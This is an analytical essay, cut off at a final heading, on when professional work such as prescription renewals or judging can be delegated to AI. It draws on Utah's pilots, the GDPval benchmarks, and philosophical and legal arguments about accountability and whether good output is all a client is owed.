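# Accountability and Human Agency as Criteria for Delegating Professional Work to AI

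## What it means to hand a professional task to AI

Delegating professional work to an AI system means giving it a task, or the decision within that task, that a doctor, an official, a scholar or another trained person would otherwise handle. People have argued about whether to do this since at least the 1970s, when computers could do very little of this work. Part of the argument is about output quality, meaning how good the finished diagnosis, draft or paper is, regardless of who or what produced it. The rest is about what else people get from a professional, including someone who knows their case and must explain the decision if asked.

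Since January 2026, a pilot in Utah has let patients ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The system reads the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who checked those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97%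 of all the cases checked, which means the second physician agreed with the system in roughly two out of three disputed cases.

The sample is small, and the reviewing doctors work with the company. The measure also counts agreement by either doctor, so adding a second doctor can raise the score but never lower it. But even if the results are accurate, and the system drafts exactly the renewal that a woman's own doctor would have written for her blood-pressure tablets, we still have to ask what else she was owed.

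Quite a lot, in the view of the board that oversees doctors in the state. In a letter of April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello raises a different loss in the commentary behind Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians use an expiring prescription to get a patient through the door, and then check on everything else. A perfectly correct renewal can cost her that visit. (The pilot limits the number of refills before she must see a clinician, which helps.)

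Doctronic fairly replies that many patients weren't getting this attention anyway. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical contact. This is a reason not to compare the machine with an ideal doctor, but it leaves open what the patient could have demanded from a real one.

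### Four degrees of delegation

Much of the dispute in Utah is about how much the state has let the system do. An AI system can be involved in the same renewal in four ways.

In one arrangement, the system only advises. The doctor reads the woman's record, forms a view and writes the renewal, while the software flags a drug interaction or suggests a question. In another, the system gathers the history and drafts the renewal, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until a physician approves it. The Doctronic pilot began with this second arrangement. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still stated on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that every request needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation.

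At the third degree, the system decides subject to review. It sends the renewal straight to the pharmacist, and a physician looks at the case afterwards and can step in. At the fourth, it decides alone, and no physician sees the case unless the system refers it. Drafting differs from deciding in when the output takes effect. A doctor who reads the file a week later may be as careful as one who reads it beforehand, but the woman will already have been taking the tablets for a week.

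A newer Utah pilot moves a single task in stages from drafting almost to the fourth degree. Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs of the face and prescribes creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, they check weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out, and from then on they review at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To move up a stage, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the cases it must hand over immediately.

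The software does the same job at every stage, but the share of patients whose case a human considers falls, perhaps to one in ten by the end. For the other nine, this is substitution, meaning delegation in which no human exercises judgement on the individual case. Monthly sampling protects patients as a group because it can catch a system that has started to go wrong, but it does nothing for the individual patient whose file was not sampled. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes much the same complaint, describing human review under such designs as "episodic rather than continuous".

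Small design details therefore matter a lot. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that in Doctronic's second phase, physicians review the next 1,000 patients retrospectively, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they review a 10% sample. Reviewing all 1,000 would make the arrangement decision subject to review, whereas reviewing only 10% would make it mostly substitution.

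The name on the prescription doesn't settle which degree applies either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the system. A physician who approves a protocol is approving a rule, and may never have heard of the woman with the blood-pressure tablet. The pharmacist who dispenses the drug can still refer any refill to a physician at the company, but only after the system has made its decision.

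### One error and five kinds of responsibility

In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, describes the sort of case that worries doctors, in which a patient comes for a renewal and happens to mention a headache or a rash. Suppose the woman tells the system about a rash. The system treats it as unrelated, and the pharmacy receives a 90-day renewal that no doctor has yet looked at. The rash turns out to be a reaction to the tablet, and she ends up in hospital. Who is responsible?

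The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished some of the meanings of "responsibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his distinctions to computers, along with later additions by philosophers who thought that people confuse responsibility with liability.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to find and the least informative. The software's output helped cause the harm, as did the engineers who set the threshold for referring a case, the pharmacist who filled the order and the officials who let the pilot run. The woman also helped cause it by swallowing the tablets, but nobody would blame her.

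A separate question is whose role included a duty to catch the rash. Under the agreement with the state, the company takes full responsibility for monitoring and operating the system. The physician whose name is on the prescription has a role that normally includes a duty to assess the patient. The patient's original doctor also had such a duty, but may never hear of the renewal.

The answerable person is the one the patient can properly ask for reasons, and who can defend or revise the decision. The named physician can explain the protocol but not why her rash was disregarded, because he never considered it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the example of a bank loan in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. An applicant turned down by a human adviser can ask why, mention that she is a student and so qualifies for a different offer, and go to a supervisor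 if that fails. An automated system with no field for student status cannot take that fact into account. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, depends on having a person who can hear the challenge.

Accountability adds consequences, because others can demand an account, judge it and impose a penalty. For a doctor, those others include the state's licensing division. In the Utah agreement signed in October 2025, the division promised not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures the public that an accountable practitioner is behind every order and that licensing standards remain untouched. As far as professional discipline is concerned, those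 assurances are hard to reconcile with the division's promise. The company remains accountable to the state, which can end the agreement at any time.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. The same agreement preserves every legal remedy open to an injured patient, and the state requires companies to insure themselves or bear the risk. In March 2026 Mello noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, but the state now says its contracts bar companies from such broad disclaimers. The woman therefore has a decent chance of being compensated.

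She could be fully compensated and still find nobody who can tell her why the harm happened. A licensing board can also hold a doctor accountable when there is nothing to compensate, by disciplining the doctor for careless renewals that by luck hurt no one. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum urged people to keep accountability and compensation separate because having to answer for harm pushes people to build safer systems, and paying a settlement may not. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody meets the conditions for giving the answer the harm seems to call for.

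### What makes the work professional

None of this would matter much if renewing a prescription were purely clerical. Doctronic's proposal comes close to treating it that way, calling refills "repetitive administrative tasks", but the board insists that they are clinical decisions.

In the pilot, physicians agreed with 69% of the system's decisions to hand a case over and thought the rest too cautious. They wanted more information in 9% of the cases it would have renewed. Together, these figures imply that between a fifth and a quarter of requests needed more than a routine renewal, allowing for cases where a second doctor disagreed with the first. Most refills are therefore fairly clerical, but it is hard to tell which ones.

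Professional work, as meant here, has four features. The first is expertise the client cannot check. The woman can't tell a sound renewal from a bad one until she feels ill. The computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey called such relationships fiduciary, meaning that one side has special knowledge and the other relies on it to make better decisions. They were writing about software designers and their clients, but the description fits doctors and patients at least as well.

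Because she can't check, she also needs someone with a duty to act in her interest when deciding, for instance, how much caution her case deserves. In an ordinary practice the doctor decides this for each patient, but in the pilot it depends partly on how the company configures the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some referrals overcautious. That may be good for patients, but it is also a professional judgement that a product team makes about thousands of people at once. The state has tried to guard against the temptation to refer fewer cases by writing agreements under which a company gains nothing from doing so.

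Third, there is the licence, which the state grants to trained people and can take away. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) points out that, strictly, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The waiver doesn't make the software a licensed practitioner, and each prescription goes out under a human physician's licence.

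The last feature is discretion to depart from the rules. A doctor can halve the dose, switch the drug or decide that the guideline doesn't suit this patient. Doctronic's system can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed or hand the case over. This seems a sensible way to limit software to the rule-bound part of the job, but it works only if the system can tell when a case falls outside the rules, and recognizing such exceptions is a large part of discretion.

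Other professions have these features to different degrees. Policy drafters usually hold no licence, and the public relies on their work without having chosen them. Historians have no licence either, but most readers can't check their work against the archive.

### Human agency

Agency is a person's capacity to set aims, weigh reasons, decide, and take responsibility for the decision. It is similar to capacity-responsibility in Hart's scheme, which is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and act on the conclusion.

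The doctor with the woman's file might learn that the tablets make her patient dizzy, and that her patient cares more about gardening without falling over than about a few points of blood pressure. The doctor can then change the goal of the treatment, and she has to answer for that choice afterwards. The system in the pilot can only answer a question fixed in advance, which is whether to continue or refer.

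A person can also stay involved in the process but lose most of her agency. In 1996, K. Cass wrote about expert systems, an earlier kind of software that advised on specialist problems. Cass identified two things that undermine an expert user's responsibility: a policy obliging her to follow the advice whatever she thinks of it, and a lack of information about the circumstances. A physician who must clear a queue of drafts from a summary screen could face both. Patients have agency too, and the Utah pilots allow for some of it by letting them ask for a human at any point without giving a reason.

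### The 1979 IBM slide

Discussions of delegating professional work to AI often start from a page attributed to IBM training material from 1979, though its origins are uncertain. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who later reported losing the original in a flood. IBM's archivists could not find a copy. Contributors to the forum Metabunk have read other text showing through the paper, which lists the computer's authority, responsibility and accountability, and describes its accountability as "none whatsoever".

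The argument needs more than the premise that a computer cannot be held accountable to conclude that a computer must not make management decisions. It also needs to assume something like this: someone must be accountable for every management decision, and no human can be accountable for a decision that a computer made. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is disputed. One Metabunk contributor flatly denies it, arguing that whoever delegated the authority is accountable.

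Even so, the slide has some justification. On a common philosophical view, a person is responsible only for what she controlled and could have foreseen, and a manager who turns a decision over to an opaque system may be unable to control or foresee the result. Goetze takes this problem seriously and adds that better accuracy doesn't remove it, because even a very accurate system makes some errors and somebody has to answer for them. Goetze argues that the people who build and deploy a system should take responsibility for it, much as parents do for a child they don't fully control, by explaining what it did, apologising and putting things right, but doesn't conclude that computers must never make decisions.

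The philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys mostly land in a similar place. They agree that responsible people cannot hand over all responsibility to computers, which is a good deal weaker than a ban. (Whether some decisions should stay with people even when a computer would make them better is a further question, on which the philosopher James Moor and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took opposite sides in the 1970s.)

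On this reading, the slide's premise supports letting a computer decide only once there is a person whom others can question and, if necessary, penalise. Utah's named prescriber looks like an attempt to meet that condition, but the pilot meets it only in part because the licensing division has promised not to discipline that prescriber.

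## The argument that better output is enough

The case for letting software renew the blood-pressure tablets is easy to state:

1. On this task, the AI system's output is at least as good as the professional's.
2. Good output is all that the professional owes the client.
3. So the AI system should do the task.

When an AI and a professional do equally good work, quality gives nobody a reason to switch, but price and speed usually do. If one prescription renewal takes two minutes and an identical one takes a week, most patients will want the quick one.

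Both premises are much older than today's systems. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies comparing trained professionals with a simple statistical formula at predicting, for instance, which psychiatric patients would recover or which prisoners would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in nearly every study, and the results were broadly similar in later reviews of many more studies. Meehl left some room for judgement. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In practice, though, experts who are free to override a formula tend to do so more often than they should.

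Richard and Daniel Susskind's 2015 book *The Future of the Professions* is a well-known defense of the claim about what professionals owe us. In their view, people consult professionals because they have a problem and lack the expertise to solve it. They see professions as one way of providing that expertise, and an expensive one that leaves many people without help. A patient wants to be well, and if something else makes her well more cheaply, the Susskinds see little reason to protect the doctor's role for its own sake. Their argument is most convincing where the real alternative is no doctor at all, which is roughly what Doctronic said about renewals in Utah.

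### Competence as a matter of evidence

Moor's main point in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) was that we have to find out by observation whether a computer does a task well enough. Some critics at the time held that computers couldn't make decisions at all. Moor answered with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula as it played more games. It eventually beat a human champion. If deciding means surveying the options, comparing them and picking one, the program made decisions. Others objected that people were merely using the computer to decide. Moor replied that a country also uses its president to make decisions, and the president still makes them.

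Nobody knew in 1979 how far computers would advance, and Moor thought both optimists and skeptics were too confident. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus considered further significant progress extremely unlikely.

We can judge a decision-maker by its record and by the justifications it gives, and how much each matters depends on the kind of decision. Standards are clear when we can mark every decision right or wrong, as with betting on horses. We can then judge a bettor by how often they pick winners, and their explanations don't matter. Standards are fuzzy when at least some of the decisions are hard to mark, as with grading essays. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but we can ask why she gave an essay a B and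 judge her answer. Most decisions lie somewhere between these two cases.

Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics by applying more than 200 rules. It could explain why it requested a test result and how it reached its conclusion, so a doctor could check a recommendation without knowing the program's overall record. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, but they disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so the figure isn't strictly a score out of 100. The Utah figures have the same weakness. The reviewing physicians often disagreed with each other about the disputed renewals, so the measured agreement depends partly on which doctor reviewed the case.

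### Which decisions to forbid

Moor considers three rules that might keep a computer out of a job even if the evidence shows it does the job well, and calls all three "dubious maxims".

One proposed rule would stop computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. This has some merit, since life would be worse if a computer chose which shoe we put on first. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives, our wish to make those decisions would be a poor reason to let people die. Another rule would reserve for people the decisions they make more competently. But factory work and long space journeys may be so dull or dangerous that we should accept slightly worse decisions from computers to spare people from them.

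He thinks the last rule, which would forbid any decision that people can't override, is the most reasonable of the three. His counterexample is a world in which computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents rise sharply whenever a passenger takes the wheel. This shows that passengers shouldn't override the car in traffic, but it doesn't rule out letting people recall the cars or change how they drive, which is probably the kind of override most people care about.

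He does accept one prohibition, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by those goals, so if a computer changed them, we'd have nothing more basic to judge the change by. He thinks this would leave computers plenty to do, because people rarely revise their basic values.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that we can't keep to this prohibition because values are already mixed into the decisions computers make. Doctronic's adjustable threshold for referring patients to a physician supports her case. A cautious setting makes many patients spend time and money on referrals, while a relaxed one will miss more rashes. The setting therefore fixes how much inconvenience we accept to avoid one injury, which is a priority among values, even though nobody would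 call the setting itself a basic value. When a system learns the setting from past cases, perhaps nobody chose it. A weaker rule, that people should know which trade-offs a system makes and be able to change them, might survive her criticism.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum would have forbidden much more. He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that we couldn't tell a computer. He accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in court or in the clinic, but wrote, in a passage Moor quotes, that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In his view, a computer is an outsider to human affairs, so its grounds for deciding are bound to be inappropriate.

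Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing missing information with missing competence. A doctor from abroad can treat people whose culture she doesn't share, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be able to treat one. Moor also thought Weizenbaum's word "bases" was ambiguous. If it meant the machine's inner workings, we don't demand to inspect those in other people. If it meant the justifications the machine gives, those might be excellent. I don't think any quality test can fully answer Weizenbaum, though, because he had already granted that the output might be correct and was objecting to the idea that correct output is all we should want.

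Moor also thought that good output is not enough. He held that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how its competence has been demonstrated, and why using it serves our values better than using a person. He worried that economic pressure would stop them from asking. A company might announce that the computer has decided on a 20% cut in staff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

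### Volokh's contest

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that we should decide whether a machine is good enough by looking at its output rather than its method. If a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, he thinks we should use it, whether or not we'd call it intelligent. He then imagines a program that writes legal arguments as well as a lawyer, and asks whether we should let it be a judge. He counts the written opinion as part of a judge's output, because he doubts that anyone would trust a machine that handed down rulings without explaining them.

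He calls his contest the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers each carry out ten tasks. A panel of ten experts rates the results without knowing who or what produced them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

A machine only has to match the average worker in most jobs, because it replaces the people an employer would really hire. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railroad couldn't hire a whole crew of John Henrys. The same is true of drivers and translators. In more demanding jobs, the machine should be compared with the more skilled people who would be hired for them. A company with billions at stake should compare translation software with the first-rate translators it can afford, and an AI proposed as a Supreme Court justice should be compared with experienced appellate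 judges.

This is a fair standard for a whole system, but an individual client may not have an average professional. If the woman in Utah has an excellent doctor, a program that beats the average could still be worse for her. A court or health service that replaces all its professionals at once will help the clients of weak ones and may harm the clients of strong ones, and we can't tell from the average how many clients are in each group.

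Some work has no answer key, so the panel needs a criterion. For questions of law, Volokh proposes persuasion, though findings of fact would need a different test. The program would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best argument. If that argument persuades expert panelists, he reasons, they have concluded that the result is correct. He expects this to be his most controversial claim, and I think it's his weakest. A losing argument may look weak only because the program missed a better version of it. And if developers pick the programs that persuade panels most often, they will get programs that are good at persuading panels even when the answer is wrong.

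The last step in the argument is to promote the program from adviser to decision-maker. A program would first draft opinions for a judge, and if judges kept adopting the drafts, it would be allowed to decide cases itself. Law firms promote associates to partner on similar evidence, and magistrate judges become district judges. The acne pilot in Utah promotes its app in a similar way. But an associate who makes partner takes on new duties that clients can hold her to, while the program gains authority without new duties.

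### GDPval and its scores

Something close to Volokh's contest now exists for much of office work. OpenAI researchers built it and described it in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, pharmacists, accountants and social workers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task took an expert about seven hours on average. In one, a golf-club concierge has to write up the procedure for booking guest houses. Trials of diagnostic accuracy and benchmarks for government work make similar comparisons in narrower fields.

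The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. Other experts in the same occupation were given the request and reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour. They could probably guess who had produced some of the work, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so by Moor's standards much of this work is fuzzy.

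Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was the best model in the 2025 results. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' later *GDPval* poster (2026) puts the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These appear to be the latest published scores against human experts.

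"Wins or ties" is a generous measure. Two equally good workers who tied a fifth of the time would each score 60%, so a model can score above 50% and still be slightly worse than the expert. This hardly matters at 84.9%, because graders preferred the human's work in only about 15% of comparisons. OpenAI both sells the model and runs the test, but I'd be surprised if that explained more than a small part of a result this large. AI output now seems to be at least as good as the experts' for tasks like these.

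The phrase "tasks like these" limits the claim quite a bit. The test gives the model a complete request and has it answer once. It leaves out work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, specialist software or talking to other people. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out more of the context for itself. The woman's renewal also goes wrong at the stage of working out the context, where somebody has to realise that the rash matters before the renewal becomes easy to write up.

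Newer models are mostly ranked on a different benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with each other. It gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Claude should beat that model about 82% of the time. No human expert has a rating on the scale, and adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a high rating can't show that a model does the work as well as a lawyer or a nurse.

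The ranking doesn't track general ability very closely. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) placed it about 45 points below its predecessor on these tasks, although it scored higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index. Astra took about half as many steps per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time the models save, and their numbers help explain why anyone would want to promote a program from drafter to decider. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The expected time with a model is then

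model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

because the expert redoes whatever isn't good enough. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but with review and a win rate of 39% the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. The win rate has risen a lot since. Even so, if experts accepted every single attempt but still spent 109 minutes checking each one, the job would get only about three and a half times faster. Nearly all the remaining saving comes from dropping the reviewer.

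### Who made the mistake?

A panel can count errors only if people agree on what an error is. The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran ran into this problem when they tested AI models on experiments that other researchers had designed for judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had considered a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Sympathy for the defendant affected the judges, at least at the margins, but not the model. "The AI was a formalist," Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

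The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, which Lawtee summarises in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger sues after being injured in an accident while getting a lift from a friend. The court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent, and the University of Chicago Law School adds that they sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

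Anyone would call getting the facts wrong a mistake, but it is harder to say whether sympathy is one. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces part of a Washington Post article about the earlier experiment. The article suggested that the result might show either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom", and that these might be the same thing.

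I think a perfect score against an answer key is impressive evidence of good judging under firm rules, but weaker evidence under flexible standards. A firm rule might be that the law of the place of the accident applies. A judge who then picks another law because she feels sorry for the passenger has made an error. Under a standard, the judge might instead have to decide which place has the closest connection to the dispute, and two careful judges may weigh the circumstances differently. Marking one of them wrong requires somebody to have already decided how much each circumstance counts.

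Posner raises the same question about marking law exams in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, asking who is mistaken when a human and a machine give different grades. He suspects that AI grading will be more consistent "and therefore fair". Consistency is part of fairness, since a student's grade shouldn't depend on whether the professor is hungry. But a grader that makes the same error on every exam is also consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make grading fair.

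### Fewer errors and more harm

Even when everyone agrees on which decisions were errors, counting them can mislead, because some errors are much worse than others. A better measure is expected harm. For each kind of error, we multiply its probability by the harm it does, and then add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

In an invented example, a human professional errs in 10% of cases and each error does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm per case is 0.100 units. An AI system errs in only 6% of cases, but one in ten of its errors does 10 units of harm, while the rest do 1 unit each. Its expected harm per case is (0.054 × 1) + (0.006 × 10) = 0.114 units, which is 14% more than the professional's even though the system makes 40% fewer errors.

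The result depends heavily on what share of the system's errors are severe. In this example, the two are equally safe when that share is about 7.4%, and the system is safer when it is lower. So when a company reports that its product makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, we also need to know how many of those mistakes are severe.

Few studies measure this, but GDPval provides a rough measure. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a label that covered things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If 3% of the errors in the invented example were severe, each severe error would have to be about 23 times as harmful as an ordinary one before the AI system did more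 harm than the professional. A wrong diagnosis seems to me more than 23 times as harmful as a badly formatted slide. But the experts rated only the model's losses, so we can't tell how often they would have called the human experts' work catastrophic. The estimates of time and money saved also leave out catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

Expected harm is still an average, so it doesn't show whether errors happen together. A thousand doctors make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, but a thousand clinics using the same system may all miss the same rash for months.

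### Does the real reason matter?

Even if the AI system wins the blind contest and does less harm, the argument still depends on the claim that good output is all the client is owed. The legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies this claim for court judgments, even when their quality is not in dispute. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi 2024) starts with two imaginary judges. One is a Martian with perfect knowledge of physics, who can work out from the positions of particles what ink marks a human judge would have made on the page. The other is a "syntax monster", which predicts the same text from patterns in everything people have written. Both produce exactly the judgment a good human judge would have written.

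Suppose the court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster's true answer would be that certain strings of characters tend to follow certain other strings. That isn't the kind of thing that could justify an order, so Tom could reasonably dismiss it. On this view, an AI system also bases its decisions on correlations, and making it more accurate won't change that. Even if its written opinion contains excellent reasons, the decision wasn't based on them.

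Volokh anticipates this objection and says only that an AI judge should give reasons that support its decision, which needn't describe how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this isn't enough, because in hard cases the law may allow several defensible outcomes, and one of them is right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons. A justification written afterwards can't supply this. A human judge could consider the case afresh and provide a real rationale, but that would make the AI's decision pointless.

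The requirement is modest enough that a judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least the right sort of answer. It also doesn't apply everywhere. An economist's forecast, for example, can rest on correlations as long as it is accurate. Much of diagnosis looks like forecasting in this respect, but deciding how much risk a patient should run or who gets a benefit looks more like judging. The objection also has awkward consequences. Some courts already issue payment orders that a judge copies from software, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that these would be open to challenge.

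One reply is that human judges are no better. Their decisions come from neurons, they may not know their own motives, and they may write an opinion to fit a result they have already chosen. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this reply compares the wrong things, because the counterpart of neurons is the electrical activity in a computer's circuits. Reasoning emerges from neurons at a higher level, so a judge's decision can rest on reasons even though no single neuron contains one.

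But I think this answer helps the other side. If reasoning can emerge from neurons, it might also emerge from statistics. Ebrahimi Afrouzi responds that algorithms reduce to their circuits whereas minds don't reduce to brains, and that AI systems only ever predict what people would approve of. Philosophers still disagree about whether minds reduce to brains. The claim about prediction fits a system that imitates text better than one that developers have also trained by rewarding answers that work. The best reply to the objection is therefore that it assumes nothing an AI system does could count as deciding for a reason, which is what it needs to show.

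We can get some evidence of whether an AI responds to legal reasons by changing the reasons and seeing whether its decision changes. Posner and Saran did roughly that with GPT-4o. Its rulings changed with the precedent but not when the defendant was made more likeable. A system that responded to legal reasons would behave this way, but so would a very good predictor of strict judges, so the result probably won't settle the disagreement about the syntax monster.

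Juries are a harder case for the objection, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits. A jury gives no reasons, its members may have voted for different ones, and its discussions are secret, yet we accept its verdicts in the most serious cases. Perhaps this is acceptable because juries only settle facts, which is more like forecasting, or because it is enough for each juror to have a reason. The paper leaves this unresolved. If we can accept a jury's unexplained verdict because of who the jurors are and how the court chose them, then we value the people and the procedure there more than the rationale.

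AI could also spare people long waits. A litigant who waits three years for a hearing might happily take an instant ruling with a borrowed rationale. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the queues come from underfunding, which governments could choose to fix. But the litigant can't make them fix it, so she may still prefer the instant ruling.

### When the rulings stay the same

Another objection concerns automation's effects on other people rather than the machine's reasoning. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass argues that replacing a judge with a computer would change the legal system even if the computer could one day give the same rulings with the same explanations.

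The argument uses the idea of behavioural equivalence from computer science. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if an observer can't tell them apart, so whether they are equivalent depends on the observer. Suppose two programs add 47 and 85. One uses the method children learn in school, which takes three operations. The other repeatedly adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, which takes 85 operations. Someone who sees only the result, 132, can't tell the programs apart, but a programmer who also sees how fast they run can.

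Most proposals for AI judges assume a single observer, who sees the ruling and the reasons for it. But defendants, prosecutors, lawyers, reporters and voters all watch different parts of the process, and together they see nearly all of it. Some of them will notice any replacement, and they may act differently because of it. Blass gives the example of the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which aimed to make American judges' sentences more uniform. Its largest effect was on defendants, most of whom took plea deals instead of going to trial because sentences had become easier to predict.

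The panel in a blind contest can't detect this, because it reads the opinions and never meets the defendants. Likewise, the physicians who checked Doctronic's renewals in Utah could agree with every one without noticing if patients had stopped coming in for check-ups.

Blass also describes a judge who never needs to change a word of her clerk's drafts. One day she stops reading them and plays solitaire instead. Nobody outside her chambers can tell, and the rulings are as binding as before. Most people would still be angry if they found out. A defender of the output argument has to say either that they'd be wrong to be angry or that the judge owed the parties something besides a good opinion. I find the second answer much more natural.

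The best reply is that every reform changes something for somebody. Judges once wrote all their own opinions, and now their clerks draft many of them. Supreme Court justices used to have their own clerks summarise each petition, but many now share a single memo, a change that some people blame for the Court's shrinking caseload. If any visible difference were a reason to refuse a reform, courts could never have hired clerks. Blass agrees and doesn't ask for a ban, but proposes listing who will notice a change and then weighing what they gain and lose under four headings: the information the process produces, how decisions are made, the outcomes, and how people can take part.

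A defender of AI judges can accept all of this by counting those effects as output too. This preserves the claim that good output is all we owe people, but it makes it much harder to prove that AI output is better. The 84.9% on GDPval comes from comparing finished documents, and it doesn't measure whether defendants would still go to trial or patients would still see a doctor.

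## Who answers when delegated work is wrong

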